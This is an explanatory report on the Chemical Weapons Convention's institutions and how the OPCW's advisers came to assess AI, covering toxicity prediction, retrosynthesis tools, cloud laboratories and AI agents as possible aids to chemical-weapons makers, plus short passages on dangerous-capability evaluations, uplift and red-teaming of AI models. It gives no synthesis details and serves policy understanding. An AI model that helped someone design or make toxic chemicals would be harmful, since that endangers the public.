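# The Chemical Weapons Convention's institutions and artificial intelligence

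## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid, and who runs it?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It has been in force since 1997 and binds 193 countries, called States Parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, implements it. OPCW staff collect governments' reports on chemicals and chemical plants, send inspectors to check them, and verify the destruction of weapons stocks.

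Artificial intelligence has become part of this work because chemists now use software to design molecules and plan how to make them, and someone who wants a poison could use the same software. In March 2026 a group of scientists advising the OPCW published a report on the subject. AI companies and government institutes have also tested whether AI models could help someone make a chemical weapon. The treaty determines what the scientists could recommend, who in The Hague could act on it, and how.

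### The prohibitions

Under Article I, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, to transfer them to anyone, to use them, or to engage in military preparations to use them (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article I General Obligations*). It also undertakes to destroy the chemical weapons and production facilities it has, and any chemical weapons it abandoned on another State Party's territory. It may not use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

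The promise in paragraph 1(d) is broader than the rest. States Parties may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention forbids to a state. "Anyone" includes armed groups, companies and individuals as well as other governments. A government that gave a terrorist cell technical help with a chemical weapon would therefore breach the Convention even if no official handled a toxic chemical. The promise binds only states, however, and national law applies the ban to private people and companies.

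### The general purpose criterion

Under Article II of the Convention, all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances that react to form them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a purpose the Convention permits and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, defines chemical weapons without relying on a list of poisons.

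Both halves of the rule rest on wide definitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin and however someone made it. The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
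- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on using toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even when empty, and so does equipment specifically designed for use with them.

Whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon under the Convention depends on its intended use and quantity. Chlorine can kill people who breathe it, but chemical companies make it in bulk and it appears on none of the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. A waterworks may lawfully keep as much as it needs to disinfect drinking water. If a soldier fills a shell with chlorine to poison people, both the gas and the shell are chemical weapons.

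Under the quantity test, a laboratory can justify keeping a few grams of a nerve agent to develop antidotes, but not several tonnes, whatever purpose its director claims.

Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers substances that nobody had thought of when governments negotiated the text. A newly invented poison is a chemical weapon as soon as someone makes it for a forbidden purpose, and no committee has to add it to a list first. However, purpose is harder to establish than chemical identity. An inspector can identify a substance from a sample, but has to infer what its owner meant to do with it from the amounts, the equipment, the records and the owner's explanations.

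### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Under Article II, they identify the toxic chemicals and precursors to which verification measures apply. The Schedules help inspectors decide where to look first, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals they list.

Schedule 1 is the strictest. The OPCW's (2019) edition of the treaty's Annex on Chemicals gives the criteria for it, as does the *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical can be listed because it has already been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon. It can also be listed because of the risk it poses, if it has a structure closely related to that of a listed chemical and comparable properties, is toxic enough and otherwise suited to serve as a weapon, or is the precursor in the final step of making a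 listed chemical. Another consideration is that it has little or no permitted use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 includes some that industry makes in large commercial quantities.

States report on these chemicals through declarations. According to the OPCW's summary of Article III, a new State Party has 30 days to submit its first declarations, which cover any chemical weapons and production facilities it has. Article VI sets out the regime for checking civilian industry. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, states must declare plant sites that produce, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals above set thresholds, but for Schedule 3 chemicals they declare only the sites that produce them. Companies must report this information to their own government so that it can report to the OPCW.

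Inspectors then compare declarations with what they find on site. Most inspections are routine and take place at industrial plants and at sites where states are destroying weapons. A State Party that suspects another of violating the Convention can also ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of a site in that state. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the commitment to accept these inspections as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

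This arrangement leaves a gap between what is illegal and what the OPCW routinely sees. Holding a toxic compound as a weapon is just as unlawful if it is on no Schedule, but the compound does not trigger the Schedules' reporting duties. Two provisions partly close the gap. The Verification Annex, which sets out the inspection procedures, requires states in Part IX to declare plant sites that make unscheduled organic chemicals above set quantities, and allows inspectors to visit them. Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility also includes plants that make an unscheduled chemical, if that chemical can serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country.

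### How the ban reaches people and companies

The Convention binds governments, which must turn it into domestic law because it is "not self-executing", as the OPCW put it in a paper on national legislation. In a country that has passed no such law, a prosecutor may have no offence to charge.

Article VII requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention forbids states to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. A state must also extend those penalties to its own nationals when they act abroad. In the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this second duty covers "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the Convention allows but does not require a state to prosecute its companies for what they do in another country.

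Each State Party also sets up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and with other members. Besides passing criminal laws, states must regulate the firms that handle toxic chemicals. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London-based organisation that helps governments draft such laws, bases this requirement on the duty under Article VI to make sure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes within the state's jurisdiction.

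According to the OPCW (2024), 164 of the 193 States Parties had reported adopting laws to implement the convention. In 128 of these, the laws covered all of what the OPCW calls the initial measures, and in 36 they covered only some. The other 29 had not yet adopted legislation or had not sent in information about it. The same act may therefore be a serious crime in one member state and hard to prosecute in another.

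### Who decides

Article VIII creates three organs: the Conference of the States Parties, the Executive Council and the Technical Secretariat. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VIII The Organization* gives their powers in full.

The Conference is the principal organ and meets once a year. Every State Party has a seat and one vote. Members try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to allow more negotiation, and the decision then needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Conference elects the Council, appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget. It also adopts the programme of work, which sets the number of inspections, according to the OPCW. About every five years it holds a special session, the Review Conference, to examine how the Convention is working in light of new science. The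 next is due in 2028, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

If a state breaks the rules, the Conference can restrict its rights and privileges within the OPCW, recommend further measures, and refer grave cases to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. It cannot expel a state, because Article VIII protects membership. It also cannot amend the treaty at an ordinary session, because that requires a separate Amendment Conference.

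The Executive Council runs affairs between the Conference's annual sessions. It has 41 members, elected for two years, with seats allocated by region and some weight given to the size of national chemical industries. Substantive decisions need 28 votes, two-thirds of all members. The Council supervises the Secretariat and considers doubts about whether a state is complying. It can ask that state to fix the problem by a deadline, inform the other member states, and recommend action to the Conference. In urgent and serious cases, it can take the matter directly to the United Nations. It cannot impose penalties itself.

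Elections to the Council are political. In its October 2026 statement, Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using nerve agents and of using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. A month later Russia lost its bid for a seat, winning 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia remains a State Party and can vote in the Conference.

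The Secretariat is the OPCW's staff of inspectors, scientists and administrators. It is led by the Director-General, who serves a four-year term that the Conference can renew once. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over the post in July 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Secretariat processes declarations and carries out inspections, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. Article VIII also obliges the OPCW to consider using advances in science and technology in its verification work, which gives the Secretariat a legal reason to look into AI. But if inspectors have doubts that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat refers those doubts to the Council. It can also spend only what the Conference approves and members actually pay.

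Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million annual budget was missing at the end of 2026, largely because of unpaid US contributions. According to an American weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Washington had paid 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October, which would leave about €13.6 million outstanding. Dallafior told staff that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a shortfall of this size would not by itself cause the United States to lose its vote.

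### Who advises

The Scientific Advisory Board only advises. Article VIII provides for it so that the Director-General can give the other organs and the States Parties specialised advice on science. The Director-General appoints its members for their expertise, in consultation with States Parties, and they serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The Board reports to the Director-General, who writes a response. The Director-General then sends both documents to States Parties, as the OPCW's *Science Advice Diplomacy and Communication* (2019) describes.

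The Director-General can set up a temporary working group of Board members and outside specialists to study a subject more closely. Hotchkiss and Clapham, writing for the OPCW, explain that each group has written terms of reference and a fixed mandate, often of two years. The group on AI had a one-year mandate, for 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 States Parties and included employees of technology and chemical companies, according to its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026).

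A working group's recommendations do not bind governments or companies. The group's findings go to the Board, and recommendations then go to the Director-General. If a proposal needs only staff time, the Director-General can act on it within the existing budget. If it needs new money, the Secretariat has to write it into a draft budget, the Council has to submit that draft to the Conference, and the Conference has to adopt it. A proposal that would place new legal duties on states needs the states' agreement.

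### The AI terms

A *language model*, such as a chatbot, is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it learns much of what the text contains, including chemistry. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time, so one year's frontier model is usually an ordinary model soon afterwards. Its chemical ability comes with its general ability, since nobody builds such a model specifically for chemistry.

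*Retrosynthesis tools* are much narrower. In retrosynthesis, chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it, step by step, to simpler substances. The software learns patterns from records of past reactions and proposes such plans. Its users include drug researchers. Some tools are commercial services and others are free to download. Someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work to carry out a plan.

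A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Testers may ask the model expert-written questions, have specialists probe it, or watch people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with its help. These evaluations don't measure how often users intend harm.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with only the other resources available, such as textbooks and a search engine. Suppose that 10 of 100 beginners complete a stand-in task using a search engine, and 25 of another 100 complete it using the model as well. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift depends as much on the user's skill and other resources as on the model. A model that repeats what is in any library may answer every question correctly and still provide almost no uplift, and a model that greatly improves a beginner's chances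 may help a trained chemist very little.

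## How did AI reach the OPCW's agenda?

AI reached the OPCW through its scientific advisers. In 2012 the Scientific Advisory Board told States Parties in a report that scientists worldwide were sharing more data and building larger databases of chemicals, particularly biologically active ones. AI models for chemistry learn from such databases. In 2017 the Board held a workshop in Brazil on new technologies for chemical security, where participants discussed uses of AI. In the OPCW's March 2026 report, the working group on AI began its history of the subject with these two events.

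### A field to watch, 2018 to 2022

The Board reviews developments in science and technology for each Review Conference. Its 2018 report to the Fourth Review Conference included a section on big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the Board and the Secretariat continue to assess technical fields of growing relevance to the Convention, such as "computational chemistry, Big Data, informatics and artificial intelligence". The recommendation required no new body, budget or rule.

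In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. They took a model that designs possible medicines and normally avoids toxic compounds, and had it look for toxic ones instead. In about six hours it proposed 40,000 potentially toxic substances. The researchers made and tested none of them, so the experiment showed how fast a computer can suggest candidates, but not how many would be as poisonous as predicted or how many anyone could actually make. Stickings was still citing the result two years later in *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*.

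Three months later, in June 2022, the Board held a two-day workshop in The Hague on AI-assisted chemistry. Outside partners helped to organise it and the European Union paid for it. Participants looked at drug discovery, laboratory automation, and software that plans and improves chemical syntheses. The working group later traced the workshop to the 2018 recommendation, so the experiment may have made the subject more pressing without being the reason for the workshop.

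In September 2022 the Board asked the Director-General to consider a broader workshop on emerging science and technology and what it meant for the OPCW's work, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2023). The Board cited as reasons the AI workshop and another on trends in the chemical industry.

### The 2023 Review Conference

The Board gave States Parties its assessment in February 2023, in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023). The report drew on 21 meetings and workshops, with 227 presentations and briefings, held since the previous Review Conference. AI appeared in one section of the 2018 report and in many sections of this one. The Board called AI a "highly disruptive cross-cutting technology with an unparalleled flexibility of application", and explained that chemists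 were using it to discover compounds, find ways of making them, predict properties such as toxicity, and run laboratory robots.

The Board saw benefits in AI, noting "the many opportunities it may afford in terms of strengthening the verification regime". It also hoped AI would speed up research on medical treatments for people exposed to chemical weapons and help replace hazardous chemicals in factories with safer ones. But it saw dangers too, and wanted the OPCW to watch "the ease and speed with which new toxic non‑scheduled chemicals may be designed" and how easily and quickly someone could find ways to make them. It recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry, looking at "the opportunities it presents" as well as the risks.

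A newly designed poison would still fall under the general purpose criterion, but it would be non-scheduled, meaning that it appears on none of the Convention's Schedules. AI could therefore widen the gap between what the Convention forbids and what inspectors routinely see.

The Board also thought that many scientists working across disciplines were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work, and it encouraged States Parties to promote codes of conduct. It removed the references to scientific literature from the published report and offered States Parties a full version on request, so outside readers cannot check which studies shaped its view of AI.

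Fernando Arias, Dallafior's predecessor as Director-General, replied on the same day. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), he called the spread of AI "particularly striking" and listed its possible uses before its dangers. He said AI might fill gaps in data by predicting the properties and hazards of chemicals. It might also strengthen verification, protect staff by letting robots do dangerous work, and speed up the search for treatments.

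Arias and the Board both worried that AI would make it easier to discover new toxic chemicals. The Board also mentioned ways of making those new chemicals, while Arias mentioned "novel routes to existing toxic compounds". Such routes pose a different problem for inspectors, because the Schedules help only if a weapon-maker uses the precursors they list.

The Board and Arias both complained that scientists had published very little about four groups of chemicals that States Parties added to Schedule 1 in 2019. Software that predicts how poisonous an untested chemical is could help the OPCW protect its inspectors from these substances, but it could also help someone choose a poison.

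Arias asked the Board to follow AI "with renewed interest", to explore what it could do, and to identify specific opportunities for the Secretariat. He acknowledged that the pandemic had left the Board less time for this work because its members could not meet in person for three years.

The Fifth Review Conference met from 15 to 19 May 2023 and adopted nothing on AI. Delegates could not agree on any substantive outcome and adopted a report recording the lack of consensus, according to *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), from the CWC Review Conference Report, a bulletin that covered the meeting. The conference therefore neither endorsed nor rejected the Board's advice on AI. The Director-General took the next steps, which did not require a decision of the Conference.

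Meanwhile, in 2023 the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that States Parties had declared, its largest task since 1997. The Board had already advised that attention should move to preventing them from re-emerging. AI was relevant to that aim because it might help someone design or make new chemical weapons.

### The expert meeting and the decision to set up a working group

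On 22 and 23 April 2024, Arias hosted ten outside experts, two of them members of the Board, at the OPCW. He wanted scientists to tell him what AI could already do and what it was likely to do next. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, reports that companies including IBM and Google DeepMind took part. The meeting was meant to produce a paper telling States Parties the main scientific considerations and findings, according to an OPCW (2024) report on its Advisory Board on Education and Outreach.

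The Secretariat sent States Parties its takeaways from the meeting and its plans on 23 May. Arias later described the result in general terms as a deeper understanding of AI and its opportunities and potential risks.

A month after the meeting's takeaways went out, the Secretariat explained its thinking more fully in an invitation to States Parties for a conference in Rabat. In the OPCW's *Global Conference* (2024), it warned that people could use AI to create new toxic substances that existing detection equipment or regulations would miss, and that an AI-based cyberattack could disrupt a chemical plant with catastrophic results. It also wrote that AI could help defend against chemical terrorism. It saw a need for "immediate action to explore its capabilities in greater depth" but proposed no controls.

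The Board met from 27 to 31 May, just after the Secretariat had sent out its takeaways. It heard from three chemists who use computers to plan syntheses, optimise reactions or predict the properties of compounds. It then recommended a temporary working group on AI, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). The Board reasoned that AI was affecting more and more of the chemical sciences and would therefore affect the Convention. Because the field was moving so fast, the Board wanted the group's questions drawn up carefully, ideally at a preparatory workshop, so that the answers would be useful in practice.

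Two smaller exchanges at this session show how limited the OPCW's own capacity was. The Board suggested that the Secretariat employ or borrow specialists in areas such as AI and synthetic biology, and ten months later the Board was still asking for more staff with expertise in emerging technologies. The Board's chairman, Günter Povoden, also suggested it could be useful to "red-team" emerging technologies, or deliberately probe them to find their limits and potential. Cormac O'Reilly, the official who supported the OPCW's working group on terrorism, saw some value in the method but had no immediate plans to use it. The OPCW was relying on what experts told it about AI rather than testing the systems itself.

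Arias accepted the recommendation on 4 July 2024, in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), and announced the working group to the Executive Council on 9 July. He told the Council that AI was making chemistry "cheaper, faster, and more effective" and that the OPCW must always consider how people might misuse it. He observed that most laboratories that use software to run and improve their own reactions were still at the research stage and required expertise and experience in chemistry. He also noted that one of the research groups the Board had heard from already recognised that others could misuse its methods and was taking precautions.

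The most significant change since 2018 was that a separate group of specialists would study AI, which the Board had previously covered alongside its other subjects.

### The Berlin speech

Arias had spoken much more gloomily in public between the Board's recommendation and his reply to it. On 28 June 2024 he gave the keynote address at a conference in Berlin on how AI might affect chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office organised and hosted the conference.

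Stickings reported the speech for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Arias said that AI was "perhaps the most worrying, challenging factor" among the new technologies affecting weapons. He said very little was clear about AI, but that it clearly represented "a high risk", and that "we will not be able to neutralise completely the risks". He thought AI would make existing weapons more precise and more lethal, and would weaken a disarmament system already in poor condition.

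In the OPCW's own account, Arias called for continuous discussion so that AI would strengthen international arms control and not undermine it. The two accounts are compatible, and news reports tend to favour the most alarming lines. But the claim about lethality went further than anything in the summary of the Board's 2023 report. The Board had been concerned about the design and synthesis of new chemicals, whereas Arias was talking about the effect of existing weapons. Stickings quoted no evidence from him for that claim.

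Günter Sautter, who was in charge of arms control at the German foreign ministry, also spoke there and was more specific about policy. He said governments should look at whether export control arrangements needed to change, and he thought the world might have to "readjust the line" between scientific freedom and responsibility. The Secretariat did not take up either idea in its later accounts of the Rabat and Shanghai meetings.

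### Rabat, October 2024

Morocco and the OPCW held the first global conference on AI and the Convention in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. In its invitation, the Secretariat said it wanted to help States Parties understand what AI meant for carrying out the Convention, relate the subject to wider United Nations discussions, and inform future policy. It cited the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had called for closer alignment between international norms and how developers build and release AI.

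The OPCW's working-group report gives the attendance as 190 participants representing 46 States Parties, about a quarter of the Convention's members, from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. A joint press release on the closing day rounded the number of participants up to 200. Each state could nominate at most two delegates and had to pay for them, which probably kept some poorer countries away.

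Nasser Bourita, Morocco's foreign minister, opened the conference with Arias. According to the Moroccan news agency MAP, he listed four aims: to deepen discussion of new kinds of multilateral disarmament, to improve shared understanding of the challenges of AI, to find ways of using AI to strengthen the Convention, and to use it for peaceful chemistry and development. He also proposed giving the Board more resources to study AI. He was worried about who would benefit from AI, saying that 60 per cent of Africans had no internet access and that less than 2 per cent of the data used in AI was located in Africa.

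In their joint press release, the OPCW (2024) and Morocco highlighted AI's "transformative potential" for peaceful chemistry, verification, and chemical safety and security. They also recognised that terrorists and other non-state groups might use AI in ways that threatened the Convention's purpose. Participants wanted more research, training and responsible governance. The Secretariat promised to make any AI technology it developed available to all States Parties, and the OPCW and Morocco stressed that every region, including Africa, should have access to the benefits.

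It is not entirely clear which states paid for the conference. In June, Stickings reported that Qatar, China, Germany, Spain and South Korea would finance it. After the conference, TNA's *Morocco, OCPW organize 1st Int'l Conference on role of AI* listed the supporting states as China, France, Germany, South Korea, Qatar and the United Kingdom. Some states may have given support other than money, and the donors may have changed between June and October. Arias thanked the states that had contributed financially when he addressed the Conference of the States Parties a month after the conference, but did not name them.

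The day after the conference closed, Hong Li of the OPCW said at the United Nations in New York that widely available language models such as ChatGPT might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for making chemical weapons, according to Defense News. The Board had not mentioned this danger in its summary for the 2023 Review Conference. In 2023 it had written mainly about specialist software for designing and making molecules. People who would not know how to use that software can use a chatbot, so concern was beginning to extend from skilled chemists to beginners.

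By November, the Executive Council had also added an item called "Emerging technologies", which included AI, to its agenda. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024), Arias welcomed the item as a way for States Parties to exchange views and, "when ripe", to take decisions. It gave governments a regular occasion to discuss AI at the OPCW, though they had not yet decided anything about it.

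### The working group and the Shanghai workshop, 2025

The working group started on 1 January 2025. Its task was to establish how AI affected the Convention's object and purpose, and what risks and opportunities AI created for implementing the Convention. The European Union and the United States funded its activities, and China hosted the second of its three main meetings.

In April its chairwoman, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, told the Board that language models could propose ways to make specific chemicals and that automated equipment could then carry them out, so a whole synthesis could run without a person, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). Nine months earlier Arias had stressed how much skill and experience such systems still required. The emphasis had moved from the technology's limits to its capabilities, though both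 statements can be true, since a laboratory can demonstrate something long before others can easily repeat it.

The Secretariat's main event of 2025 was a workshop in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June, which it organised with the Chinese government under the theme "AI for Good and for All". The OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for a Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety* (2025) describes the workshop as a pilot project that the Secretariat proposed in response to one of the main recommendations from Rabat, which was to use AI for peaceful purposes and international cooperation. The Secretariat invited senior officials and industry representatives responsible for overseeing AI's implications for chemical safety and security in developing countries and countries with economies in transition. Chemical safety concerns accidents, while chemical security concerns theft and deliberate misuse.

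The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) records 39 attendees from 28 States Parties. The Secretariat had offered to pay travel and living costs for a limited number of participants. It named China as its partner in organising the event and mentioned no other donor.

The participants heard 13 presentations and visited a chemical industry park and a university. Speakers presented China's system of AI regulation as a case study. In the sessions on industry, speakers described how AI could improve production and safety, and one expert showed robots that patrol chemical plants day and night. Participants raised worries about data privacy, malfunctioning AI, jobs, and the widening gap between countries with the technology and those without it.

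Speakers on security and terrorism warned that malicious people were finding it easier to obtain new technologies. They said that someone could use AI drug-discovery tools to create toxic chemicals or design dangerous proteins and toxins. In another session, participants watched a demonstration of an online AI tool that charts ways to make known and unknown compounds. The organisers included it as an example of progress in research, and it is the kind of software that worried the speakers on terrorism.

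At the final discussion, participants recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own functions, including verification and inspection. They also wanted it to develop AI guidelines in line with the Convention. The Secretariat concluded that chemical safety and security should be a priority for AI training. It planned to run an AI course every year and add an AI module to other programmes. It also asked States Parties to help fund more of this work.

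### How the meetings weighed danger against benefit

All of these meetings covered both the risks and the benefits of AI, but in very different proportions. The Berlin meeting was mostly about risks. At the April expert meeting in The Hague, Arias asked about risks and opportunities together. The Rabat and Shanghai meetings leaned towards benefits, as the Secretariat had intended. The Rabat conference's full title described AI's role "in advancing the implementation" of the Convention. Only two of the conference's nine topics were plainly about hostile acts: cybersecurity in chemical plants, and the prevention of chemical terrorism and illicit transfers. The counterterrorism session also covered how AI could help with inspections and detecting hazardous chemicals.

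The audience explains much of this. A foreign ministry with an interest in arms control hosted the Berlin conference, which was about weapons. The Shanghai conference was for officials from developing countries, many of whom wanted access to AI. The OPCW also has a duty to these countries. As it explained to the Board in 2022, it runs training, fellowships and laboratory support under Article XI of the Convention, which covers the peaceful uses of chemistry. A conference that presented AI purely as a threat would have offered their governments little and might have looked like a first step towards restricting their access.

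Voluntary contributions also helped put AI on the agenda by paying for the June 2022 workshop, the working group, much of the Rabat conference, and the OPCW's competition for research on AI. Donors could influence which activities took place by choosing what to fund, but there is no evidence in the record that they dictated the conclusions. China helped pay for the Rabat conference, hosted the workshop and a meeting of the working group, and used the workshop to present its system of AI regulation. The European Union and the United States paid for the technical study.

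The benefits also became more concrete over time, while the dangers stayed general. By September 2025 the Secretariat had an annual course and a training module, and was studying several uses of AI. Its invitation to the Shanghai workshop and its account of the event listed the same three dangers of misuse in almost the same words: new toxic substances, cyberattacks on chemical facilities, and the malicious use of automated weapon systems. The working group repeated the list in the introduction to its report. Neither the joint press release from Rabat nor the account of Shanghai includes an estimate of how much AI would help someone make a chemical weapon, or an example of anyone trying to use it that way.

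One reason is that the Secretariat can run courses but cannot regulate software companies, and another is that training is easier to plan than risks are to measure. The working group had more time and expertise than any of the conferences, and its questions included how to recognise misuse.

Governments were still waiting for the working group's answers when the Conference of the States Parties met in late 2025. South Korea welcomed the group's work and referred to the "dual nature of AI" as both a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification and a possible source of new risks (Republic of Korea, 2025). Members met in December to draft their report, and the group's mandate ended on 31 December.

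## What chemical weapons dangers did the OPCW's advisers see in AI?

The working group on AI concluded that AI could reduce the skill and time someone needs to design or make a toxic chemical, and that remotely operated laboratories could make the attempt harder to notice. It based these conclusions mostly on published reviews of the technology, and did not estimate how likely such misuse is or how much AI would help someone who tried it.

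### How the group worked

The Director-General gave the group one year, 2025, and six technical areas to cover:

- predicting how to make a chemical;
- making chemicals automatically or by remote control;
- collecting, protecting and checking data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the readings they produce on instruments;
- combining data from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

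The 15 members split into four subgroups. Most of what the group wrote about misuse came from the subgroups on synthesis and automation (the largest) and on prediction and sensors. The other two worked mainly on how the OPCW could use AI.

For each area, the Director-General's terms of reference required the group to consider what AI had newly made possible, which obstacles would be hard or impossible to overcome, and what outside factors might speed up or slow down progress. The group also had to consider which "red flags or anomalies" could help identify misuse. It met in full in April, June and September and held regular video calls in between. It heard 13 presentations from invited experts, 10 from its own members and three from the Secretariat. The whole group had to agree on the findings and recommendations by consensus.

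The group said in the OPCW report that it had focused on developments that mattered directly to the OPCW and its members "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". It therefore concentrated on tools that chemists can already buy, download or build, and did not forecast what AI would be able to do in five years. Its members recognised that their findings would soon be out of date, and their first recommendation was to keep monitoring developments in AI.

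### What has made chemical weapons hard to make

A recipe alone is not enough to make a chemical weapon. According to the OPCW report, a weapon-maker has needed tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists pick up at the bench and cannot easily write down. Chemists use it to work out why a reaction has failed, improve the reaction and scale it up. A weapon-maker has also needed precursors, specialised equipment and suppliers willing to provide them.

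AI affects some of these obstacles more than others. A program can suggest a plan, but it cannot supply a controlled chemical or a fume cupboard. The group was therefore concerned about machines that take over some of the practical skill and laboratories that let customers use someone else's materials and equipment, as well as software that gives chemists information.

### Choosing a chemical and planning how to make it

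Property prediction software estimates how toxic, volatile or stable a chemical would be before anyone makes it. Drug companies use it to discard harmful candidates early. The group warned that someone could use the same predictions to look for harmful candidates, as in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment. Some of these tools are open to the public, and a person can screen many molecules without doing laboratory work that others might notice. The group thought this was becoming feasible for people with little formal training in chemistry.

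The group's best figures on accuracy came from a 2018 study by Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues. Their model averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, covering 190,000 chemicals. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model recognises toxic chemicals and how often it recognises harmless ones. When repeated, the animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time on average. The study is good evidence that software can sort chemicals by hazard, but weaker evidence that it can rank unfamiliar and extremely poisonous substances. This is because models learn from published data, and there is little of it on such substances, including the nerve agents that States Parties added to Schedule 1 in 2019.

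Retrosynthesis tools can propose a route to a chosen target, suggest reagents and recommend reaction conditions. The group concluded in the OPCW report that the tools can therefore "lower technical barriers to synthesis planning" and save time. It was particularly concerned about access, because anyone can download some of the tools, and some vendors offer theirs with little or no check on who the user is.

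### Laboratories run from a distance

In a cloud laboratory, a customer designs an experiment and sends the instructions over the internet. Robots handle the chemicals, run the instruments and return the results. Providers charge by subscription, institutional agreement or use, and the laboratories can run day and night. The group cited a 2025 paper by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. The group said public information on the laboratories' number and type was still limited.

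Cloud laboratories mainly change who can use a laboratory. In a self-driving laboratory, software decides which experiment to do next. The system runs a reaction, measures the result, changes the conditions and tries again. Some self-driving laboratories also accept remote users, as cloud laboratories do.

The group's clearest example of a machine replacing practical skill came from one of its members, Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), he described an automated reactor that a first-year undergraduate used to complete a complex synthesis. The machine gave the student advice a supervisor might give, such as that an ingredient was being added too quickly or that the colour was wrong. His team had also used language models to turn written procedures into code that laboratory machines could run.

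This supports the idea that equipment can supply some tacit knowledge, but the case involved one student in a specialist laboratory whose staff had built the machine. It does not show how a stranger would do without that support. Hein described self-driving laboratories as tools that make chemists more capable rather than replace them, and thought they suited shared research facilities better than ordinary laboratories.

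The group expected AI agents to connect these stages. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, using other software. The group wrote that agents could already coordinate design, evaluation and optimisation, and could explore several strategies at once over long periods. If an agent could also send instructions to a remote laboratory, a user might need to supply little more than the goal.

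Remote work may also make secret weapons programmes harder to detect. Authorities have traditionally watched for purchases of particular chemicals and equipment. A cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither, because the provider already has them, and the provider's own purchases may look normal for a busy laboratory. The group concluded that watching purchases "may provide only a partial picture". It also cited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper, which pointed out that cloud laboratories complicate export controls. A cloud laboratory may send materials across a border, but it may also transfer technology as data and instructions, which customs officers do not see.

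Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, said at the April meeting that new synthesis techniques might let people make chemical warfare agents in quantities below those that states must declare. She saw this as a reason to ask whether a system built on Schedules could still limit the spread of chemical weapons.

However, the company running a cloud laboratory can check who the customer is, refuse a job and keep a record of every instruction. Someone working in a private workshop faces none of these checks. The group acknowledged that digital records could make laboratory work more transparent, depending on how providers design and run their systems. A careful provider might notice a weapon-maker whom the authorities would have missed, but a provider that doesn't scrutinise its jobs might do the work for them.

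### Misleading the detectors

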